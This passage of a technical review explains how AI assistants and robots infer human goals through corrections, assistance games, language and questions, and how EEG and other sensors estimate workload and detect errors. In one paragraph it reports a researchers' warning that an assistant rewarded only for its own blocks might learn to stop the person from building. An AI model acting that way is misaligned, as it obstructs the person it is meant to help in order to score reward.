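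Here $\xi_r$ is the robot's path, $\xi_h$ is the path the person seems to have intended, $\Phi$ adds up each feature along a path, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If the intended path keeps the cup closer to the table, the weight on closeness to the table increases. The robot then replans the rest of its movement with the new weights. A robot pushed away from one obstacle can therefore also avoid the next one, which a robot that only bends its path would not do.

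The rule keeps a single best estimate of the weights rather than a probability for every possible set of weights, because the full calculation is too slow to run while the arm is moving. In a simulation simple enough to run both methods, the single estimate did only slightly worse than the full calculation.

People are imprecise when they push a robot arm with seven joints. Suppose someone pushes the cup down towards the table, raising the closeness feature by 0.4, but also pulls it towards themselves, lowering the distance feature by 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight on closeness to the table rises by 0.2, as intended, but the weight on distance from the person falls by 0.05. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a version that updates only the weight on the feature that changed most. A simulated clumsy person, who tended to pull the cup towards themselves, had to correct the robot during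 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two versions behaved identically.

Ten people then tried the learning robot and an ordinary one that returned to its path after a push. The robot started each task with a mistake, such as tilting a cup or carrying it over a laptop. People pushed the learning robot less hard and for less time, and its movements were closer to the target. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of the task at 5.10, compared with 1.70 for the ordinary robot. They did not find it more predictable, and one participant said that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode".

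The learning problem was easy because the robot had to learn only one weight in each task and already had the right feature to apply it to. The researchers also told people what the robot should do so that success could be measured, but people may be less consistent about their own preferences.

A second study, with 12 people, compared updating every weight at once with updating one at a time. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, updating one weight at a time gave the robot more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, this method disturbed the angle less, but the robot learned the height less well. In both tasks, the method caused fewer updates in the wrong direction but did not significantly reduce the time or force people needed.

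Losey and colleagues treat each push as separate evidence, but a second push often finishes or undoes what the first one started. The method in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead learns from how the pushes are connected.

### When the person knows the AI is learning

A person who knows that a robot is watching may behave differently in order to teach it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not account for this. For example, making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would also show where the spare supplies are and explain what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. The ordinary approach also has a simpler flaw. A robot that adopted the person's reward function as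 its own would try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person.

They propose treating the situation as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Both try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the person and the robot, $\theta$ describes what the person wants, and $\gamma$ gives less weight to later rewards. The robot has to act on its probabilities for $\theta$. Nobody needs to add a bonus for teaching or learning, because both raise the shared reward.

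In one example, a person needs paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and each staple $1-\theta$. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, a slight preference for staples. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to ignore it would take this as a sign of a clear preference for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the two items are worth 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

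Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea with 500 random reward functions on a grid that had several areas of high reward. In their illustration, which had two such areas, a demonstrator that only tried to score well went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator that took the robot's learning into account visited both. Robots that learned from the second kind of demonstrator later scored much better. Both demonstrators were programs, but the researchers expect experienced users to start teaching this way too, whether or not the robot's designers have allowed for it.

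They also varied how consistent the robot assumed the demonstrator to be, and it did best with an intermediate value. The robot learned nothing if it assumed random behaviour. If it assumed perfect behaviour, many reward functions predicted exactly the same path, so the demonstrator couldn't show which one was right.

### Scaling up to real houses

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for every reward function the person might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the calculation exponentially easier by using the fact that the person already knows the goal. Its method also works when the person is not perfectly rational. But studies still used fewer than 20 possible goals until *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with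 more than $10^{400}$.

The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. The person can see a plan of a house, but the assistant cannot. Each block that either player correctly places or removes earns one point, and each mistake loses one. Some help requires little information, such as digging out the foundation once the person has outlined it, but adding the final decorations requires a good idea of the plan.

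A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed to train an assistant to help a person build with blocks. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to keep the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

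The new method separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates which block belongs at each position in the finished house and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves, and chooses the one with the best expected result. This adapts AlphaZero, an algorithm that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. With a simulated person, the new assistant built 27% of each house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard algorithm, and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

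Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the new assistant, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. On a five-point scale, they rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For instance, when a person removed one or two blocks from a wall that was too high, it would remove the other extra blocks.

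The imitator was a weak comparison because it learned from only nine sessions with a human helper, plus simulated building. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained on people's ratings, as most chatbots are. They suggest that chatbots could also learn through assistance games, with a hidden task as the goal and another model judging whether the chatbot completed it. This would reward a chatbot for asking about a goal it was unsure of, but they have not tried it.

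### When the model of the person is wrong

To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a program to simulate the person. They compared eight, and the noisily rational one was a poor match for real people. After three minutes, it had built 79% of a house, while people had built 25%. Its average loss at predicting people's moves was 12.23 (lower is better), compared with 1.89 for a program that imitated recordings of people.

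The imitators, by contrast, predicted single moves well, but their small errors added up, and after three minutes they had built only 8% to 10% of the house. The best compromise used planning to choose among moves to which the imitator assigned a high probability. It built 26% in three minutes and had a loss of 1.98.

Assistants trained with the two programs that simply pursued the highest score were least helpful to other simulated people, and those trained with the compromise were most helpful. An assistant that expects an extremely efficient partner will draw the wrong conclusions when someone wanders about or takes a break.

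The compromise needed only 18 recorded sessions with five people, but those people were building a fixed house from a plan they could see. Someone designing their own house might change their mind halfway through. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person can end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### Combining actions with words

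An instruction can supply some of the information about a person's goal that their actions leave out. The maze program described earlier, by Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, used both actions and instructions, but only to infer the goal of a team it was watching. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant, CLIPS, that uses the same kind of inference but has to help while the goal is still uncertain.

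Suppose a person in the maze asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" and there are several red keys. For each possible goal, CLIPS computes a plan for both players, using the noisily rational model. It selects the few actions in that plan that the person would be most likely to mention, and a language model estimates how likely the person would be to use those words to ask for them. CLIPS multiplies this by the probability of the person's own moves and applies Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal. The person probably doesn't mean a key that would be useless for every likely goal. In a simulated household, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer how many the person wants.

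CLIPS updates its probabilities only on what the person does and says, not on the assistant's own behaviour. Otherwise, an assistant that has stood still so far would treat this as part of the person's plan, conclude that the person has a goal for which they need no help, and keep standing still.

It then chooses the action that leaves the fewest expected steps, given the probability of each goal. This is not always the best action for the most likely goal. Suppose goal X has a probability of 60% and goal Y 40%. Fetching the first key would leave 4 steps if the goal is X and 20 if it is Y, a weighted average of 10.4. Fetching the second would leave 8 steps for X and 6 for Y, a weighted average of 7.2, so the second key is the better choice even though the first is better for X.

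Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that CLIPS was much more accurate and helpful than a program that followed instructions literally, one that considered only actions, and GPT-4V, a 2023 model that could process images and text. Its guesses and choices of action also closely matched those of human raters. The comparison with GPT-4V is out of date because today's language models are far more capable. The problems were also small, with four gems in the maze and up to a dozen household tasks, so CLIPS could consider every goal in turn.

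CLIPS and the robot that learned from pushes both make the simplifying assumption that the person's goal is about to become known. They can hedge between possible goals, but they never ask which one is right, because under this assumption they have no reason to act just to find out more.

### Unimportant or merely neglected

Watching someone for longer does not always help an AI infer their goals, because some differences between goals never show up in behaviour. In the noisily rational model, choices depend only on the product of β and the reward, so someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly behaves exactly like someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully. Adding the same amount to the reward of every option also leaves behaviour unchanged. These ambiguities don't matter if the AI only has to predict the same choices again, but they do if it has to weigh one person's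 preferences against another's.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study a more practical version of the problem. A person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee by guiding the arm across a table several times. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The demonstrations look the same whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or cares but had too much else to think about.

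To describe this, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the path of a demonstration, $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the value of feature $i$ along it, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently they attended to it. If $\beta_i$ is zero, the feature drops out of the formula whatever the value of $\theta_i$, so similar demonstrations can't reveal whether the person cares about it, no matter how many there are.

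Their robot looks for features that vary widely from one demonstration to the next. What counts as wide depends on the feature, so they first simulate demonstrators who attend to some features and ignore others, and record how much each feature varies in each case. The robot compares the real demonstrations with these records and uses Bayes' rule to find the set of features the person most likely neglected. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that distance.

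Features that nobody cares about also vary widely, and asking about all of them would waste people's time. A language model, GPT-5.2, therefore first removes the features that a typical person would consider irrelevant. This keeps the robot from asking about a fork on the table, but it also won't ask a person who has an unusual reason to care about the fork.

When the robot learns from the new demonstrations, it gives the named feature a high β and the others a low one. For the original demonstrations, it does the opposite. Without this step, if a person stopped paying attention to the cup's angle to concentrate on the laptop, the robot would infer that they had stopped caring about the angle.

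In simulation, the robot received 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, followed by up to five new demonstrations. Asking about the features it had identified worked better than asking about random ones in all four cases with one neglected feature. It also worked better with two neglected features, though by varying amounts. The robot still did well after the researchers added four irrelevant objects and the screening step. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the robot performed well even before it asked, because paths that were good in other respects tended to stay low anyway. The simulated people always focused on exactly what the robot asked about, which real people may not do.

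Merker and colleagues then ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. Before people gave new demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed the path it would currently take, or named the feature it was unsure of. It always named the right feature, so the study tested whether naming it helped, not whether the robot could identify it. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's preferred paths, on a scale from the worst available path to the best.

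| What the robot did first | Change with equal weighting | Change with weighting by feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | – |
| Showed its current path | −0.016 | – |
| Named the feature | −0.017 | +0.021 |

Naming the feature therefore helped only when the robot also used the matching weights, and even then the gain was about 2% of the scale. When the researchers applied the same weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But a robot that has not named a feature has no good reason to assume the person focused on it. The request may help mainly by giving the robot a basis for interpreting the answer.

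The request changed what people did. Most of those who heard the feature named said they had emphasised it, while those who only saw the robot's path often misidentified the problem. But naming the feature did not significantly reduce people's workload. Five people liked it best, five preferred to see the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance. One person who preferred to see the path found it easier to make a small change to an existing movement than to start from an abstract description.

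People also understood the request in two ways. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people kept the arm as far away as possible. Others demonstrated a safe working distance, and so moved the arm closer than they had without guidance. The two groups' demonstrations pulled the robot's estimate in opposite directions. Merker and colleagues suggest showing people a picture of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name.

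The study could not test whether the robot can recognise real indifference to a feature, because the researchers had told everyone that all four features mattered. To handle such indifference, Merker and colleagues propose that the robot first ask whether the feature matters. Someone who does not care about the laptop could then say so instead of guiding the arm past it three more times.

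## Measuring workload, attention and stress

If a robot can't tell whether someone doesn't care about a laptop or is too busy to think about it, the robot could ask. A sensor that measured how hard the person was working might help the robot tell which is true without interrupting them.

But each sensor measures only something physical that tends to change along with workload, attention or stress, and that changes for other reasons too.

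### What each sensor picks up

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages through electrodes on the scalp. *Large Language Models for EEG* (Babu, Mathew and Vinod, 2025) explains that these voltages come from the combined activity of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The skull and scalp weaken and blur them, so each electrode picks up a mixture from a wide area. Researchers usually split the signal by frequency. The most important rhythms for workload are theta, at about 4 to 8 cycles per second, and alpha, at about 8 to 13. Harder mental work tends to go with more theta at the front of the head and less alpha further back.

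| Signal | What the sensor measures | What researchers use it to estimate | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltages at the scalp | Workload, drowsiness | Blinks, jaw and face muscles, closing the eyes |
| Heart rate | The heart's electrical pulses, or changes in the light that blood absorbs | Effort, stress | Movement, posture, caffeine, heat |
| Skin conductance | How easily a tiny current passes through the skin, which depends on sweat | Arousal (how activated the body is) | Heat, humidity, a deep breath |
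| Pupil size | The width of the pupil in a camera image | Mental effort, arousal | Light, which has a much larger effect |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point, and for how long | Visual attention | The layout of the screen, habit |
| Mouse movement | The cursor's position and the timing of clicks | Hesitation, stress, fatigue | The task, the mouse, the user's skill |
| Voice | Pitch, loudness and speed of speech | Stress, fatigue | A cold, background noise, the listener |

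Gaze is the most direct of these measures, but people can look at a warning without taking it in. Mouse movement and voice need no special equipment, but they give no information while the person is reading silently.

Changes in blinking can be hard to interpret. Shama, Emmanouilidou and Tashev (2026), in *Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs*, recorded people learning to fly a simulated aircraft over five consecutive days. Participants' blinks grew longer and their focus became less steady over that time, while a score of their mental load fell from 0.90 to 0.64. The researchers suggest that people had become more proficient and perhaps more relaxed. But longer blinks are also a common sign of drowsiness, and some participants may have been bored by the fifth day.

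### Why a raised heart rate does not identify an emotion

The heart has its own pacemaker, which one set of nerves speeds up and another slows down. Fear can make the heart beat faster, but so can anger, joy, coffee and climbing stairs. A wrist sensor measures only the resulting rate, not what caused it. Even a single emotion doesn't always have the same effect, because the heart can briefly slow when someone notices a threat.

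Suppose a car's software detects that the driver's heart is beating fast. Before the reading, it gave fear, anger and excitement a probability of 20% each, and calm 40%. Suppose a fast heartbeat occurs 80% of the time in fear and in anger, 70% of the time in excitement, and 20% of the time in a calm driver, who may have just run to the car. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities become:

| State | Before the reading | After the reading |
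|---|---|---|
| Fear | 20% | 30% |
| Anger | 20% | 30% |
| Excitement | 20% | 26% |
| Calm | 40% | 15% |

A fast heartbeat is useful evidence that a driver is not calm, but it doesn't distinguish fear from anger, because both make it equally likely. Skin conductance would not help much, since sweating also increases with both emotions. Software that treated the two signals as independent would estimate a higher probability that the driver was aroused, but could not identify the emotion any better. Knowing that a lorry had just swerved into the lane would help more with that.

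Models still struggle to detect arousal from brain recordings of people they were not trained on. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten EEG models could distinguish high from low arousal in such people as they watched videos. Most scored within three percentage points of the 50% expected by chance.

### Asking the person

The usual way to ask about workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own performance, and their effort and frustration, each on a scale from 0 to 100. (The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high score always means a heavier load.) In the original version, they also compare the six items in pairs and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and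 the number of times an item wins becomes its weight:

$$\text{workload} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the rating of item $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose someone plans emergency routes against a deadline:

| Item | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 |
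| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The weighted score is 65. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average, which here gives 48, so scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable.

The questionnaire gives more detail than a sensor can, so an AI system could offer different help for time pressure than for frustration. But the answers arrive after the task, when it is too late to help, and a single score can't show when the workload was highest. Asking more often adds to the workload. People also forget, judge by their own standards, and may not want an employer to know that they are struggling.

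Physiological measures do not always agree with the questionnaire. *FOCUS* (2026) uses three tasks, each with an easy and a hard version: abstract puzzles, numerical problems and the video game Flappy Bird. In earlier analyses of these tasks, NASA-TLX ratings differed significantly between the easy and hard versions of the puzzles and the numerical problems, while EEG differed significantly for the numerical problems and the game. A researcher's conclusions about the puzzles and the game would therefore depend on which measure they used, although a difference that is not statistically significant may still exist.

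EEG estimates of workload still depend on human judgment, because a decoder, the program that turns a signal into an estimate of a person's state, learns from examples that someone has already labeled. In STEW, a collection of recordings from 48 people that *MONSTER* (2025) uses as a test, participants rated their own workload from 1 to 9, and ratings above 4 count as "high". A decoder trained on these labels learns to predict how people would rate their own workload. Other researchers label the recordings by task difficulty, although a skilled person may find the hard version easy. Shama and colleagues used a score calculated from flight logs, task difficulty, and the participant's skill and rate of learning. This score relies on the assumption that, once difficulty and skill are accounted for, performance mostly reflects mental effort.

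### From brain waves to a workload score

*Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) tested whether EEG decoders for workload and agreement built in the laboratory also work while someone talks to an AI system. If they do, brain signals could give a language model feedback that its users never put into words. The study was a pilot with four men, two for workload and two for agreement.

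**Calibration.** People's brain signals differ, so the researchers fitted a separate decoder to each participant, using a short task in which they could assume they knew the participant's state. In each trial, the participant spent ten seconds either doing repeated subtractions or looking at a cross and thinking of a pleasant memory. Each condition came up 20 times, and the task took about eight minutes. People look around more when there is a sum on the screen, so the decoder could have used eye movements to tell the conditions apart. To make eye movements more alike in the two conditions, the researchers added slowly drifting spots of light in half of the trials.

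**Removing artefacts.** The cap had 64 electrodes and took 500 readings a second. Blinks and muscle movements produce much larger voltages than the brain does, so the researchers first discarded the worst 2% of the recording. They then used independent component analysis, which splits the mixed signals into components that are as statistically independent as possible. A blink, for example, tends to end up in its own component. A program classified the components, and the researchers removed those that most likely came from the eyes, muscles, heart or other sources outside the brain.

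Next, they cut the calibration recording, which had forty ten-second phases, into 400 one-second windows. They kept only the theta rhythm (4 to 7 cycles per second in this study) and the alpha rhythm (8 to 13).

**Spatial filters.** A spatial filter is a weighted sum of the electrodes. Suppose the theta source of interest reaches one electrode with a power of 4 during arithmetic and 1 during rest, and an unrelated signal with a power of 20 reaches both that electrode and its neighbour. The first electrode records a total power of 24 during arithmetic and 21 during rest, which is hard to tell apart. Subtracting the neighbour's signal cancels the unrelated one and leaves 4 against 1. The method that Mihić Zidar and colleagues used, common spatial patterns, finds such weights automatically. It looks for weights $w$ that make this ratio as large or as small as possible:

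$$\frac{w^\top C_{\text{high}}\, w}{w^\top C_{\text{low}}\, w}$$

$C_{\text{high}}$ and $C_{\text{low}}$ are tables of how strongly each pair of electrodes varies together under high and low workload. The fraction divides the weighted sum's power under high workload by its power under low workload.

**Linear classifier.** The power that comes through each filter, usually as a logarithm, becomes a feature $f_j$. The classifier adds the features up:

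$$y = \sum_j a_j f_j + b$$

If $y$ is above zero, the decoder classifies the window as high workload. The weights $a_j$ are larger for features that differ a lot between the two conditions and vary little within each. In the example with one filter, the average log power is about 1.39 during arithmetic and 0 during rest, so the natural boundary lies halfway, at 0.69. A window with a power of 3 (log power 1.10) therefore counts as high workload, and one with a power of 1.5 (log power 0.41) counts as low.

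**Continuous output.** Finally, the researchers ran the decoder over the recorded conversation as if it were live, producing a new value of $y$ 50 times a second. Neighboring values come from almost the same second of data, so 50 of them contain little more information than one. Each value shows only which side of the boundary between arithmetic and daydreaming the signal falls on, and how far from it, not a percentage of anyone's mental capacity.

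On calibration windows held back from training, the decoder was correct 67.8% of the time for the first participant and 81.0% for the second. The researchers calculated that a score above 54.1% would be unlikely by chance, which is correct if all 400 windows are independent. But neighbouring windows from the same ten seconds resemble each other. If only the 40 phases counted as independent, the threshold would be about 63%, and both scores would still be above it.

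Language models can now write and run analyses like this. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 13 of them brain recordings and written instructions for 172 tasks, and found that performance varied widely with the model and the software around it. Fixed scripts calculated the expected values, so a correct value showed that the model had carried out the analysis properly, but not that the analysis had identified the person's state.

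### What happened in conversation

The two workload participants then took part in a spelling contest run by a talking AI system. Each had to pronounce and spell ten words aloud, ranging from "book" to "antidisestablishmentarianism" and beyond.

For the first participant, average decoded workload rose by 0.08 per round, and a straight line accounted for 79% of the variation between rounds. For the second, it rose by 0.07 per round, but this was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.16). His workload peaked around round 7 and then fell. The researchers suggest that he may have stopped trying because the words had become so hard. Round 7 was one of two rounds in which the AI gave a deliberately wrong judgement of the answer, so the peak may partly reflect his reaction to that.

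The first result is encouraging because the decoder was trained on silent arithmetic and then applied to speech. But the words always came in the same order, so difficulty rose with time, fatigue and the amount of talking. Longer words also take longer to spell, and speaking moves the face and jaw muscles. Artefact removal should have taken out much of that muscle activity, but probably not all of it. A test with the words in random order would separate difficulty from time, though not from word length.

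The researchers also removed artefacts after the session, using the calibration and conversation recordings together. A live system could not use later parts of the conversation, so it might do worse.

The other two participants calibrated a decoder for agreement, meaning whether a person silently approves of what a system has just done. They watched a cursor jump around a grid and judged whether each jump was acceptable, given a target in one corner. For each jump, the decoder used the average voltage in nine consecutive 50-millisecond slices, starting 200 milliseconds after the cursor moved. It distinguished jumps towards the target from jumps away from it with 67.4% accuracy for one participant and 64.1% for the other, against a chance threshold of 56.2%.

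In the conversation, an AI system presented 60 sentences whose last words ranged from expected to very odd. In one, a woman adds chopped onions to the soup, and in another, someone eating soup tastes mould. The researchers had hoped for a brief reaction to each odd word, but the decoder's output rose and fell throughout, with no clear response to the words. The output fluctuated in the same way on the decoder's calibration data, including between jumps, so the researchers did not test the conversation results statistically.

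A likely reason is that the decoder was trained only on the moments just after a jump. It had no category for "nothing to judge", so it rated every moment of a conversation somewhere between approval and disapproval. It would at least need a way to detect which moments matter. Researchers who train AI agents on brain responses to errors similarly struggle to match a response to the event that caused it. The calibration may also have captured the wrong thing, because a jump is either towards the target or away from it, but a word can be surprising and still be correct.

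### How many alarms are true

The calibration task contained equal amounts of high and low workload, but real work seldom does. Suppose an operator is overloaded in 10% of one-second windows. A detector catches 80% of those windows (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent in 80% of the others (its specificity). Out of 1,000 windows, 100 are overloaded and the detector catches 80 of them. The other 900 produce 180 false alarms. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

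$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{80}{260} \approx 31\%.$$

During calibration, when the two states were equally common, 80% of the same detector's alarms would have been true. The share is lower in use only because the detector has far more chances to raise a false alarm.

| How often overload occurs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
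| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 10% | 80% | 95% | 64% |
| 10% | 68% | 68% | 19% |

Raising the specificity to 95% cuts the false alarms from 180 to 45, so 64% of alarms are true. The first spelling participant's decoder would roughly match the last row if it were equally accurate on both states and as accurate in real use as in calibration.

A system can also wait for several alarms in a row before it reacts. If it needed three, and each window were independent evidence, it would catch 51% of overloaded three-second periods and raise a false alarm in only 0.8% of the others, so 88% of its alarms would be true. The real improvement would be smaller, because whatever caused one false alarm, such as a clenched jaw, is probably still there a second later. The system would also react later and miss more brief overloads. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what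 the system does in response, since wrongly dimming a notification does much less harm than wrongly taking over the controls.

### Other people, other days, other tasks

An eight-minute calibration for every user is a nuisance, and the calibration may not stay valid. Babu and colleagues note that EEG varies between people and between sessions with the same person. Even a slight shift in the cap's position changes what each electrode picks up.

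Some evidence suggests that workload decoders carry over between tasks. Mihić Zidar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which decoders trained on arithmetic also worked on mental rotation, memory tests and reading. These studies all compared higher and lower mental workload, so they do not establish that a decoder could recognise when a person can no longer cope.

Researchers hope that EEG foundation models will transfer between people. These networks first learn from thousands of hours of recordings, mostly without labels, and then adapt to a particular task. The flight simulator study is a demanding test because the models had to estimate a continuous score for people whose recordings were not used in training. The best version of a foundation model called LaBraM reached an average correlation of 0.294 with the score, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation. Shama and colleagues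 conclude that foundation models did better than earlier methods, but in their results an older approach, which feeds the power in five frequency bands to a small network with a memory for sequences, reached 0.299. With only five test participants, the difference of 0.005 is too small to favor either approach. LaBraM did better with most of the simpler ways of turning features into an estimate.

Results on the small EEGMat dataset vary greatly with the method of testing. The dataset contains recordings from about 35 people who were either resting or doing mental arithmetic, and the task is to identify which in people the model has not seen. In *AdaBrain-Bench* (2025), the foundation models LaBraM and CBraMod were 85.8% and 88.9% accurate, compared with 73.9% for the best traditional model. Lu and colleagues tested the same two models on EEGMat and got 49.5% and 50.0%, which is no better than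 guessing. The main difference is probably that *AdaBrain-Bench* retrained the whole of each model for the task, while Lu and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of the fixed models. Lu and colleagues also set aside only a tenth of the people for each test, so three or four unusual participants could change the result.

Lu and colleagues tested models on a dataset with three levels of workload, where guessing would score 33.3%. The best fixed model scored 49.6% on people who were not in the training data. But no model scored above 36% on new recordings from people who were in the training data, which should have been easier, so there is reason not to put much weight on the 49.6%.

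Larger comparisons, which cover many uses of EEG besides workload, mostly find that foundation models perform better, but they disagree on how much better. *NeuralBench* (Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2026) found them only marginally better than networks trained from scratch for a single task. One of those networks, with 150,000 parameters, ranked close to foundation models hundreds of times its size. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found the specialised networks competitive on many tasks. The broadest and most recent comparison, *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable to foundation models. It tested 30 of them and 25 specialised models on 57 tasks, and the foundation models won on most tasks.

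Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of the initial training by comparing each model with an untrained copy. The training raised the average score by 8.2 percentage points when all the labelled data for a task was used, but by only 0.4 points when 2% of it was used. This is disappointing for anyone hoping to replace calibration, because a new user can supply only a few minutes of labelled data. More initial training does seem to help. When Chen and colleagues increased it from 600 to 30,000 hours of recordings, average scores rose by 6.7 points on people who were in the labelled data and 4.2 points on people who were not. Lu and colleagues found that larger models tended to do better, but Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found no consistent advantage.

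Decoders that rely on a full set of electrodes are also less robust when the next dataset has a different electrode layout, according to *Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction* (2026). In the flight simulator study, the caps had 26, 28 or 32 electrodes, so the researchers averaged the features within nine regions of the head. Averaging usually worked better than keeping one electrode per region. It also let them add 14 people with other caps to the training data, which improved the estimates for the test participants.

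To test transfer between days, researchers need recordings of the same people on several occasions. One public dataset, which *DARE-EEG* (2026) uses, has 15 people who each came back twice, a week apart, to do several tasks at once at three levels of difficulty. Its creators checked the levels against participants' ratings, performance and heart rate, which showed that the harder levels demanded more of these people. Levels checked this way are a better basis for training a decoder than difficulty alone.

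Attention has proved no easier to decode than workload. Lu and colleagues tested the models on recordings from 21 people whose alertness varied. In classifying alertness into three levels, the best fixed model scored 44% on unfamiliar people and the best fully retrained one 50.5%, against 33.3% for guessing. When the fixed models instead had to predict from brain signals the proportion of time a person's eyes were closed, which a camera can measure directly, most did about as badly as always predicting the average.

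## Using brain responses to errors as feedback

An error-related potential is a brief brain response, visible in EEG, that appears after a person notices an error. Because it follows a particular event, it is easier to look for than workload, which can last for minutes and has no clear beginning. If someone sees a robot arm reach for the wrong cup, a decoder can examine the second or so of EEG after the arm started to move and estimate whether the person thought the move was wrong. The person does not have to speak, press anything or even intend to give feedback.

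Researchers began to study the response closely with EEG in the early 1990s, in people who had pressed the wrong key in reaction tests. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, list several other triggers: finding out that a choice was wrong, having a device do something other than what was commanded, and watching someone or something else make a mistake. Most experiments on learning from the response use the last trigger, which is easy to stage.

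After a person makes a mistake, the voltage at the front and centre of the scalp dips within about 200 milliseconds. When people watch a robot make a mistake, the voltage typically peaks after about 300 milliseconds and dips after 400 to 500. The timing varies with the task, and Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues could not find one fixed response shape for each kind of error. Researchers get these shapes by averaging many trials. In a single trial, other brain activity largely hides the response, so a decoder that has to classify each move separately makes many mistakes.

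### The first live experiments

Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) showed in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* that a device could learn from these responses while a person watched it. Twelve people watched a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one on separate days. Only the person knew the target. The device began with random moves and made 100 moves in each run. Its only reward was −1 when the decoder detected an error and +1 otherwise. The decoder was right about 73% of the time, which was enough for the devices to reach about 12 targets per run, compared with about 2 for random movement.

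Iturrate and colleagues checked whether the decoder was detecting which way people's eyes moved instead of what they thought. They tested whether the same decoder could distinguish one direction of movement from another, and it could not. The arms also learned to reach targets that had not appeared during calibration.

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, used people's brain responses to errors, decoded live, to teach a robot arm what three hand gestures meant. The decoder's balanced accuracy averaged 90% with the real arm, but ranged from 73% to 98% among the seven people. The arm made about 5 wrong moves in 60. The researchers had first trained it on three examples of each gesture with perfect feedback, which helped.

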